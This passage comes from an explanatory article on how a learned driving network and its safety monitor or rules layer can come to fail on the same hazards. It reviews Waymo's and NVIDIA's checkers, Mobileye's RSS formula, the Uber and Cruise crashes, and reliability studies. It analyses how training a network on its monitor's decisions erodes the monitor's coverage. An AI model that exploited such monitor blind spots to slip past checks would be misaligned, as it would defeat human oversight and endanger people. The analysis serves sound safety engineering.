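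The identity of the network is also uncertain. Huang presented it as Alpamayo, a model that produces a written explanation along with each planned path. But according to an NVIDIA guide (2026), updated in August, the published Alpamayo models run in data centres as teachers for smaller networks. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with those smaller networks in late 2026 or early 2027.

### Waymo's validation layer

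Waymo runs Level 4 robotaxis, which must reach a safe state by themselves within their operating area because there is no driver to take over. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) summarises the company's methods.

In a post on the company's lessons, Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai writes that a neural network should not drive unchecked. An independent layer in the car checks every path the driving software proposes against hard physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Thirumalai told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety requirements at the scale it operates. He gave no test results. Axios points out that the kind of safety standards Waymo favours would also benefit the company, because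 it has a head start.

Waymo calls the layer AI-based and says that it incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it may not consist only of rules. That description fits at least two designs. The limits could be fixed formulas, with a learned component deciding which of them apply. Or a network trained on examples of legal and illegal driving could judge the whole path.

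A learned component could plausibly help because traffic law has exceptions that depend on the scene, whereas a program can check a braking limit by arithmetic. If a police officer waves cars through a red light, a fixed rule against crossing the stop line would reject the correct path. Elsewhere in the post, Waymo uses an officer's hand signals to explain why its driving software includes a vision-language model, but it doesn't connect this example to the validation layer.

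With a learned checker, Waymo would have to verify the learned part by the same imperfect methods as the network being checked.

An earlier post, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), explains where the checker gets some of its information. Waymo's underlying model describes the scene both as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that only another network can use, and as a compact list of objects, their properties and the road layout, which other software can check. According to the post, the compact list makes it possible to validate paths while the car is driving.

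However, the same part of the model that generates the car's paths also produces signals for validating them. If the model leaves a cyclist off the list of objects, it may plan a path through the cyclist, and the checker may not detect the error. Waymo may protect against this by giving the checker its own processing of the lidar or radar data, but neither post mentions it. The posts also do not explain what the car does after the checker rejects a path. It might take the next-best path, correct the rejected one or brake to a stop.

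### The Critic

Waymo has a second evaluator, called the Critic, which evaluates driving afterwards. It checks the records of millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones for undesirable behaviour. It evaluates safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortably it brakes.

What the Critic finds becomes training data in five steps:

1. The Critic flags a stretch of poor driving in the records of driverless trips.
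2. Waymo generates a better alternative for the same situation.
3. The driving network trains on the alternative.
4. Waymo tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks that the problem has gone.
5. The new version goes to the cars once Waymo's safety reviews find no unreasonable risk.

Suppose a car comes up behind a double-parked van and brakes sharply. The validation layer lets the path through because it breaks no physical limit or law. The Critic can still flag it, and the alternative might have the car slow down two seconds earlier. This alternative is a kind of corrective label, but unlike the labels in the Surrey experiments, it can correct driving that no rule forbids and is made with hindsight, because the record includes what happened next. An onboard rules layer has to decide in a fraction of a second, without knowing what will happen.

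Waymo also uses the Critic, together with its simulator, to train the network by reinforcement learning.

Waymo argues that without a good Critic the driving network would be "grading its own homework". The Critic is only partly independent of the driving network, because both, like the simulator, are adapted from the same underlying model. Waymo uses the Critic both to find faults and to confirm repairs, so a fault that the Critic cannot recognise would get past both checks. Waymo also collects complaints and comments from passengers and local communities. These could reveal faults that the Critic misses, because a person reporting a problem, such as a cyclist who was passed too closely, does not share the model's weaknesses.

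### What the companies disclose about training

| | NVIDIA in the CLA | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| What proposes the path | end-to-end network | generative model that also lists objects and road layout |
| What checks it | evaluator and classical stack | AI-based validation layer |
| What happens after a rejection | classical stack takes over | not disclosed |
| Sources of training data | human driving, simulated driving, carefully labelled examples | human driving, driverless trips, improved versions of flagged driving, simulation |
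| Training on the checker's rejections | not disclosed | not disclosed |

NVIDIA's account of training centres on human driving. Huang mentioned human demonstrations, artificial driving video and hundreds of thousands of carefully labelled examples. The August guide lists roughly 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million written explanations of driving decisions as training data for the largest Alpamayo model. Reinforcement learning then improves the explanations and makes the model's actions consistent with them. As NVIDIA describes them, none of these steps uses the occasions when the classical stack took over.

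The network could still learn from the rules in other ways. Kani told Se that NVIDIA removes bad demonstrations from the training data, but did not say how it identifies them. If the classical stack did the filtering, the network would never learn from a drive that broke the stack's rules, but bad habits that the rules permit would stay in the data. NVIDIA's researchers also trained Hydra-MDP on rule scores, so the company knows the technique, but it has not announced that the CLA's network learned that way.

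Waymo discloses more. It trains its network on the findings of the Critic, which analyses driving logs, and says that driverless miles now far exceed the manually driven miles it used to rely on. Waymo does not state in either post that the logs contain the validation layer's rejections or that the network trains on them, though rejected paths would be an obvious thing for the Critic to look for.

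Because of this omission, the safety record is hard to interpret. Waymo reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure reflects the network and the rules layer working together. The network might have learned from the layer's rejections and now avoid most of what the layer would reject, or it might still propose dangerous paths every day that the layer stops. Comparing the number of rejections per million miles before and after a round of training would distinguish these cases.

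### A safe distance anyone can check

Mobileye's rules are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua set them out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The best-known rule defines the minimum safe distance behind another car.

The gap has to cover a bad but plausible case. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, during which it may even be speeding up, and then brakes less hard than it could. The two must not touch before both have stopped. The required gap is

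d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car ahead. The response time is ρ, and a is the highest acceleration during that time. The car behind then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead never brakes harder than B. The first two terms are the distance covered before braking starts, the third is the stopping distance from the speed reached by then, and the last is the stopping distance of the car ahead.

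Take two cars at 30 m/s, with a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s²:

d = 30 + 1 + 32² / 8 − 30² / 16 = 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 ≈ 103 m.

With these settings, the RSS safe distance at 30 m/s is 103 m, a headway of 3.4 s. The Surrey networks earned their highest reward at a headway of 2 s, which is 60 m at this speed, so RSS would reject that gap. If the rule score is the gap minus the safe distance, the score at 60 m would be −43 m.

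The answer depends heavily on the assumed braking:

| Situation at 30 m/s | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 103 m |
| Own braking of 8 m/s² instead of 4 | 39 m |
| Stationary obstacle ahead | 159 m |

A company that wants its cars to keep up with traffic has a reason to assume strong brakes. The formula is still correct under that assumption, but the car's safety depends on whether the assumption is true.

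RSS handles the stationary obstacle better than the Surrey rules, which would not begin to brake until 75 m, because it allows for the full stopping distance. It assumes braking at 4 m/s², which a car could almost achieve even on the slippery road in the Surrey tests. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.2, however, the car would need about 290 m to respond and stop, rather than the 159 m that RSS allows.

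RSS also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and places where the view is blocked. If a car follows all the rules, and RSS's assumptions about braking and response times hold, the car should never cause a collision, although other drivers can still hit it.

All these calculations start from a list of objects with positions and speeds. The rule for blocked views requires caution where something could be hidden, such as behind a parked van, but it does not help when the perception software leaves a person in plain view off the list or places them in the wrong lane. The car then never evaluates the formula for that person and can pass the RSS check up to the moment of impact. Both of the following crashes involved such a failure.

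### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's self-driving system, and a safety operator sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

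The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph (19.7 m/s). The software did not classify her consistently.

| Time before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 s | other | stationary |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary |
| about 4 to 2.7 s | vehicle and other, in turn | stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary |
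| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it never detected that the object was moving steadily across the road. The designers also had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

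With the settings used above, RSS would have required the car to start braking for a stationary obstacle about 79 m away, roughly four seconds before the impact, which would have left plenty of time to stop. But at that moment the software placed Herzberg outside the car's lane, so the formula would not have applied to her.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a rule that Uber called action suppression prevented it from braking. When the system detected an emergency, the rule held back hard braking for one second while the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. They assumed that most sudden alarms would be false and that an attentive operator would deal with the real ones. The operator was looking at a phone, and the NTSB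 named that distraction as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

When the second was up, another rule made the car brake if braking within the system's limits could still prevent the collision. If not, the car would sound a warning and slow down gently rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. This rule also relied on the operator. The warning came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

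Besides the one-second delay, the braking rules had another fault, a limit on how quickly braking could build up. Uber capped braking at 7 m/s² and its build-up at 5 m/s³. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg. By a rough calculation, full braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. With the build-up limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have achieved little. The build-up limit makes the ride comfortable, but it relies on the car always noticing hazards early.

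The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, a simpler system that could brake for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving system was in control. Uber said the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Switching it off assumed that Uber's system and the operator would together be at least as good. Volvo later simulated the encounter with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product, but even a much worse result would have been better than the actual impact at 39 mph.

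The next step is an inference, because the NTSB did not report that anyone trained a network on these records. Suppose an engineer had fed the log to a network without correcting it. During the suppressed second, the rules chose not to brake hard. At ten entries a second, that gives about ten corrective labels of this form:

bicycle in the car's path, 22 m ahead, speed 19 m/s → no emergency braking.

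The penalty signal would be just as wrong. If a network had proposed emergency braking during that second, the suppression rule would have overridden it, and the log would have recorded the right action as a mistake. The preceding four seconds would have produced no labels of either kind and would have looked like ordinary driving at a steady speed past an object in another lane.

Reinforcement learning might have corrected some of this, because the log also records the collision, and a large penalty for the collision would have discouraged the actions that led up to it. Plain copying doesn't use the outcome, so it would have kept all ten labels.

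Nobody would overlook a fatal crash, but the same rule was active on every other drive. Whenever a pedestrian stepped back in time or the object turned out to be a plastic bag, the one-second suppression ended harmlessly. The labels from that second would have had the same form as those from Tempe, and an engineer would have had little reason to inspect them.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi had barely begun to brake when it hit her at about 19 mph, and it stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, reached almost 8 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The engineering firm Exponent investigated for Cruise, which published the findings in January 2024.

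The second movement came from a rule about what to do after a collision. A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash, so the Cruise car was designed to pull out of traffic after some kinds of collision and stay where it was after others. The choice depended on how the car's collision detection software classified the impact.

That software classified this collision as a side impact. The front of the car had hit the pedestrian, who was by then low on the ground, and the software had lost track of where she was. The rule for a side impact was to pull over, and the car did so as designed. The designers had assumed that the collision report would be right and that the car would be tracking any person close to it.

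The car had evidence to the contrary. Exponent found that a wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped early because its diagnostics treated one wheel turning at a different speed from the others as a fault. Exponent compared the car with an alert human driver, who would have noticed the impact and not driven on without finding out what had happened.

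A rule such as the RSS safe distance could not have prevented the second movement either. Once the woman was no longer on the list of objects, the road ahead of the car was clear, and moving slowly towards the kerb was legal and gentle. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a collision like this one.

The label is again an inference, since Exponent examined the car's behaviour and not the training of a later network. Uncorrected, the log would have given

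stationary after a side impact, no person nearby → pull over to the kerb.

If a network had proposed to stay put, the rule would have overridden it, and the penalty signal would have trained the network against the one safe action. A rule-based scoring program that used the car's own list of objects would also have given the manoeuvre a good score, because it would have found no collision and no departure from the road, and would have counted the 20 feet as progress.

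This record is harder to repair than the one from Tempe. There, the system had recognised the danger by the last second, so an engineer could replace "no emergency braking" with "brake" and have a usable example. In the Cruise log, the description of the situation is wrong as well. If the engineer changed only the action, the example would read

stationary after a side impact, no person nearby → stay put,

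and a network trained on enough of these would stop in traffic after every side impact, including those where it ought to move. The engineer would first have to correct the situation to a frontal impact with a person under the car. For a network that takes camera images directly, the image with the woman's legs in it could stay as it was, and only the label would need to change. With the original label, the same image would have taught the network to drive on when a person's legs are visible beside the car.

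## When the rules layer and the network miss the same hazards

Training a network on the labels reconstructed from the Tempe and San Francisco crashes would have led it to repeat the rules' mistakes. A second safety component adds protection only when it catches hazards the first one misses, so training on such labels can make a car more dangerous even if it improves the network's average performance.

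### How a better network can make a less safe car

Suppose a car meets 100,000 hazards, and the rules layer misses 2 percent of them while the network misses 5 percent. (These numbers are invented.) If their misses are independent, both will miss the same 100 hazards on average (0.02 × 0.05 × 100,000).

Engineers then train the network, using the rules' decisions as labels. The hazards that the rules catch are labeled as hazards, and the network now misses only 1 percent of them. The rules miss the other 2,000 hazards, so those are labeled as ordinary driving, and the network now misses 60 percent of them.

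| | Hazards | Network misses before training | Network misses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules catch the hazard | 98,000 | 4,900 | 980 |
| Rules miss the hazard | 2,000 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 2,180 (2.2%) |

The network's miss rate has fallen by more than half, but the number of hazards missed by both the network and the rules layer has risen from 100 to 1,200, or from 0.1 to 1.2 percent of all hazards.

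After training, the figures that engineers usually have would all look encouraging. The rules layer steps in for 980 missed hazards instead of 4,900. If engineers use the same rules to mark a test, the test counts only the 98,000 hazards that the rules recognise, and the network's miss rate appears to fall from 5 to 1 percent. To detect the increase in joint failures, they would need hazards chosen without the rules. Among 1,000 of these, they could expect one joint failure before training and 12 afterwards.

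The example depends heavily on the 60 percent. The joint failure rate is

share of hazards that the rules miss × network's miss rate on those hazards,

so the network's gains on the other 98,000 hazards do not affect it at all. If training left the network's miss rate in the blind spot at 5 percent, the car would be exactly as safe as before. It would be safer if the network generalised well, for instance by learning from walls to stop for thin poles too. Training on the rules is therefore not bound to do harm, and how much it does in practice is a matter for measurement.

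### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Even components that have learned nothing from each other tend to fail on the same cases. The evidence comes from a debate about N-version programming, where separate teams each write their own version of a program, all the versions run at once, and the majority decides the output. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail on the same case once in a million.

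Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already run on several million.

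Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99 percent of tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 130 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Often the programmers had made the same mistake. One way to decide whether three points lie on a straight line is to check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for these shared faults. They do not blame a shared education either, because their first analysis found that every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

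One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of the same tests. The Irvine program would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program, even though it was right in 99.9 percent of all tests.

Other pairs did much better. Knight and Leveson's counts allow an average over all 162 pairs of one Virginia and one Irvine program:

| | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
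| Average program alone | 702 |
| Average pair, both failing | 11 |
| Average pair if failures were independent | 0.4 |

The pairs failed together about 30 times as often as independence predicts, but a single program failed about 64 times as often as a pair. Diversity helped a great deal, though far less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) defend diversity in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They note that Knight and Leveson's own experiments showed a considerable benefit on average, and they cite the Airbus flight controls, whose diverse software had apparently never had a critical failure. But they write that an average is a poor guide to one particular system, as the useless Irvine backup illustrates.

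The programs in the experiment were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, most of the student programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, and Knight and Leveson warn that other problems might give other results. A network and a braking rule also differ from each other far more than two Pascal programs do, which should reduce the overlap in their failures. But a network trained on corrective labels copies the braking rule's decisions, while the students never saw one another's work.

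Knight and Leveson also criticise a testing shortcut in which engineers run two versions on many cases and assume that an output is correct whenever both agree, which saves them from working out the right answers. Two earlier experiments had done this and so could have overlooked errors common to both versions. Engineers take the same shortcut when they check a network's outputs against the rules used to train it.

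### Pairing a complex component with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby looked for an arrangement in which engineers can validly multiply two probabilities. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could credibly claim it was fault-free. The second is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be perfect, meaning that no design fault will ever make it fail when needed.

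They therefore use a different kind of number for each component. For the complex component, A, they take the probability pA that it fails on a randomly chosen demand, which is an occasion when the system has to act. For the simple component, B, they take the probability pB that it is imperfect. The result is

probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ pA × pB.

The argument has three steps:

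1. A perfect B handles every demand, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails on every demand on which A fails.
3. Imperfection is a property of B as a whole and does not vary from one demand to the next. Once pA is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on this particular demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

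The third step is not valid for two fallible programs. If one fails on a demand, that demand is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail on it too.

In practice nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's doubts about one may go along with doubts about the other. Both components might rest on the same misunderstanding of what the system should do, for example. Littlewood and Rushby collect such doubts in a term C, the probability of a cause common to both components, and assume that the system is then certain to fail:

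probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

They suggest plausible values of 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for pA and 0.01 for pB, which give a total of about 0.00002. Half of that comes from C, which a better A or B would not reduce.

The formula can be extended to an aircraft system that a simple monitor watches. The rate of undetected failures is then at most M + F × pB, where F is the main system's failure rate and M is the rate of failures from mechanisms that the system and the monitor share, such as sensors.

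### What training does to the formula

A rules layer with a known blind spot is certainly imperfect, so pB is 1 in the invented example, and the formula shows only that the pair fails no more often than the network alone. Training lowers this limit from 5 to 2.2 percent, but it makes the car less safe by raising the true joint failure rate from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. The limit is still correct, because both true rates are below it.

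If the rules could still turn out to be perfect, the multiplication holds as long as pA is the trained network's real failure rate. That rate has to come from tests, and Littlewood and Rushby require that the test cases occur as often as they would in real operation and that the method for judging answers be sound. Using the rules to judge the answers fails the second requirement, since in the example it gives a failure rate of 1 percent instead of 2.2 percent.

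Training also ties the two estimates together. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the rules have a blind spot. A network trained on perfect rules fails on 0.1 percent of demands, and one trained on rules with a blind spot fails on 2 percent. (These numbers are invented too.) The network's expected failure rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%,

and multiplying this by the 10 percent chance of a blind spot gives 0.029 percent. But the network is at its worst in exactly the case where the rules are imperfect, so the correct limit is 0.1 × 2% = 0.2 percent, about seven times higher. Littlewood and Rushby were writing about conventional software, where neither component learns from the other. Their C could absorb this new dependence, but only if assessors made it much larger than 0.00001.

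In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a simple component that is only "quasi-perfect", but a rules layer that misses one hazard in 50 would hardly qualify.

It is also hard to claim that a monitor is perfect, because people have to choose what it checks. In 1997, during American Airlines Flight 903, a monitor on an Airbus A300 received data showing that the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The monitor's designers had considered such a rate physically implausible, so the monitor treated the reading as a failed data connection and triggered a reset. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the flight displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that "a perfect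 monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors". A network trained on that monitor's decisions would have learned to treat a real roll at that rate as a failed data connection.

Designers can also weaken a sound monitor by making its warnings depend on the state of the system it monitors. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel over Europe although there was plenty in other tanks. A fault in one of the two fuel computers kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suppose that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which would have triggered a warning much earlier in the flight and would probably cause few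 false alarms.

### A monitor that prevented a smaller share of crashes

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured how useful a fixed monitor remains as the network it checks learns. They used reinforcement learning to train one network to drive through a city in the CARLA driving simulator, and saved five versions during training. The monitor had no learned parts. It tracked objects with lidar, which the network did not use, and decided when to brake based on their distance and closing speed.

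Terrosi and colleagues tested each version in 2,400 scenarios: 150 routes, each with four levels of traffic and four random variations per level. The network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same drive with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If the monitor could have braked at any time, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the two drives could not have been compared.

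They call the share of crashes that the monitor prevents its coverage. The results for ordinary traffic were as follows.

| Network version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Version 5 was by far the safest network on its own, but with the monitor on, the car crashed slightly more often with version 5 than with version 2. The same happened at the other three traffic levels. The increase was largest, at 18 percent, on roads with twice as many vehicles, where version 5 alone would have had 26 percent fewer crashes than version 2.

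Coverage can fall without the car crashing more often. This happens if a network merely stops causing crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, because the remaining ones are harder to prevent. Between versions 2 and 5, however, the number of unprevented crashes per kilometre rose, so version 5 was getting into more situations that the monitor could not handle. The paper does not sort the crashes by type, so it is unclear what those situations were.

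Engineers who assumed that the monitor's coverage was the same for version 5 as for version 2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for version 5 with the monitor, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual average was 0.174.

The same pattern is more extreme in the invented example. The rules catch 98 percent of the hazards the network misses before training, but only 45 percent afterwards.

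These results come from a single training run, and the 4 percent increase in ordinary traffic could easily be due to chance. Even the best network crashed about once every three and a half kilometres. Because of the replay method, the monitor could prevent crashes but could not cause one by braking in front of another car. Terrosi and colleagues present their numbers as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is.

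The network in this experiment never trained on the monitor's alerts, so ordinary training was enough to lower the monitor's coverage, even though the monitor had its own sensor. Terrosi and colleagues asked whether training on the alerts would lower coverage further, but did not test it.

Their findings conflict with part of the argument for a separate safety layer. Winther and Fredriksen write that with such a layer "it doesn't really matter whether the AI continues to improve or not", because the layer treats the AI as a black box. That is true if the layer can handle every hazard. If it can't, its protection also depends on how often the network encounters the hazards it misses, and training can change that even if the layer stays the same. Terrosi and colleagues therefore want engineers to measure the safety of the whole vehicle again after every change to the network, which removes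 much of the advantage of retraining the network without recertifying the whole machine.

### Leaving unflagged situations unlabelled

In the invented example, the harm comes from 2,000 hazards labelled safe in the training data. Engineers could avoid this by training only on the interventions and leaving every other situation unlabelled.

The Surrey researchers came close to this in 2019, when they added only the interventions to the original training set. The network then needed fewer interventions, so it can learn something from them without the rest of the log being labelled safe. The researchers did not measure how the network handled hazards that the rules miss, where the benefit would have to appear.

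Corrective labels suit this approach but rule scores do not, because every situation gets a score, even when the rules miss a hazard. For example, the rover heading for a thin pole between two sensor beams received the highest score possible at its speed.

Statisticians have a correction for data in which some cases are flagged and the rest are unknown. They train a model to predict the probability of a flag, then divide by the share of true cases that get one:

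probability of a hazard = probability of a flag / share of hazards flagged.

If the rules flag 98 percent of hazards, dividing the flag probability by 0.98 gives the hazard probability, so 0.49 becomes 0.5. This correction works only if the rules miss hazards at random. The rover's sensors miss every thin pole between two beams, so the flag probability there is 0, and dividing it by 0.98 still gives 0. Leaving such situations unlabelled stops the network from learning that they are safe, but it still needs another source to learn that they are dangerous.

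### Learning from outcomes and from people

A crash with no intervention before it is direct evidence that the rules layer and the network both missed a hazard, and a label based on the crash does not depend on the rules' output. On the road, such labels are scarce, and each could involve an injury. Before training, the example contains 100 of them in 100,000 hazards.

Simulation is the natural place to collect them. The replay method of Terrosi and colleagues produces a suitable set as a by-product, because it identifies every crash that the monitor failed to prevent. For version 5 in ordinary traffic, the monitor failed to prevent 43 percent of the crashes. Terrosi and colleagues used these crashes only to evaluate the monitor, but engineers could train the next version of the network on them. However, a simulator can only produce crashes involving hazards it contains. If its designers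 left out wet floors or unusual pedestrians, the network will learn no more about those hazards from the simulated outcomes than from the rules.

Recorded human behaviour can also fill a gap, as it apparently did for red lights in the networks trained on NAVSIM scores.

Having people review the log is slow when missed hazards are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 situations without an intervention contains a hazard that the rules missed. A reviewer who picks these situations at random would have to check about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The reviewer also needs the original sensor data, because the processed log may contain the same error as the rules, as it did in the Cruise crash.

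### Keeping some rules out of training

Engineers can write a second set of rules and never train the network on its decisions. They can use this set for testing, as an extra safety layer in the car, or both.

Suppose the second set is cruder and misses 10 percent of hazards, independently of the first. It then misses 200 of the 2,000 hazards that the first set misses. The retrained network misses 60 percent of those, so 120 hazards get past all three, close to the original 100. But if both sets use the same sensor, the second might miss 1,000 of the 2,000, and 600 would get past all three. The benefit depends almost entirely on how different the second set is from the first, and Knight and Leveson's programmers show that having different people write the two sets does not guarantee much difference.

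*Hydra-MDP++* in effect tests networks on rules they were not trained on, although Li and colleagues designed the experiment to show the value of extra rules. When they graded networks on driving direction and lane keeping, those that had never trained on these rules scored slightly lower than those that had. The extra rules therefore revealed weaknesses that the original score could not. But both sets of rules depended on the same maps and object lists, so both would have missed an object absent from those.

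Each time engineers correct the network to fix failures found with the second set of rules, they indirectly train it on those rules. After enough rounds, the second set is no more independent of the network than the first, so the engineers would have to keep writing new rules or reserve one set for the final test.

### Auditing disagreements before training

The easiest way to find hazards that the rules miss may be to examine the network's behavior before it is trained on the rules' decisions. In the example, the network at first reacts to 1,900 of the 2,000 hazards that the rules miss. Engineers can find those hazards by reviewing the cases in which the network is more cautious than the rules, and then add the missing rule. After training, the network reacts to only 800 of the 2,000, so the review should come before training.

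Most logs do not mark these cases. In the Surrey design, for example, a network that brakes harder than the rules require causes no intervention, so engineers would have to log such events deliberately.

Many of them would be false alarms by the network. Even if nine in ten were, a reviewer would find a real gap in the rules in one case in ten, compared with one in 10,000 for random review in the earlier calculation.

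Engineers can easily discard this information, as the aircraft hybrids show. Christensen and colleagues always used the table's advisory when a network disagreed with it, which is sensible if the table is the specification. But the first network that Julian and colleagues tested had fewer near collisions than its table, so some of its departures from the table may have been improvements. Simulating both advisories from a sample of the states where the two disagreed would show which one was safer.

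An audit of disagreements cannot find hazards that neither component reacts to. After training, the example has 1,200 such hazards. Finding them requires a third source of information, such as another sensor, a crash in simulation or a hazard someone has placed on a test track.

### What standards ask about independence

Existing guidance on shared failures mainly covers conventional systems. According to Littlewood and Rushby, British nuclear guidance recommends that nobody claim a probability below 0.00001 for common-cause faults, however good the evidence looks. Aviation guidelines suggest that a system needing the highest level of assurance can combine a main component built to a lower level with a monitor built to the highest. This allowance is risky for a network trained on its monitor's decisions, because the monitor may be least able to catch the errors that the network learned from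 it.

ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles. IFIP (2024), a set of slides from a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing, lists four questions under its name:

- how to reduce the impact of AI errors;
- how far to reduce uncertainty;
- which safety metrics to measure;
- what numerical criteria to accept.

None of them mentions independence between a network and its monitor, though a joint failure rate would be a natural answer to the third. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) announces a paper on AI guardrails, a popular name for controls on what an AI system may do. It questions whether the idea is too simple and asks how safety engineering could provide more specific controls, especially for general-purpose AI. The announcement does not mention independence either.

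Winther and Fredriksen ask for evidence of a different kind of independence. An engineer who adds AI to a plant has to show that neither the AI nor the monitor supervising it can interfere with the plant's safety function. A rules layer on its own chip with its own power supply could meet that requirement even if all its decisions had gone into the network's training data. In the invented example, joint failures rise twelvefold even though the network never interferes with the rules while the car is driving. To detect this, an assessor would have to ask where the training labels came from and how often both components miss hazards chosen without consulting the rules.
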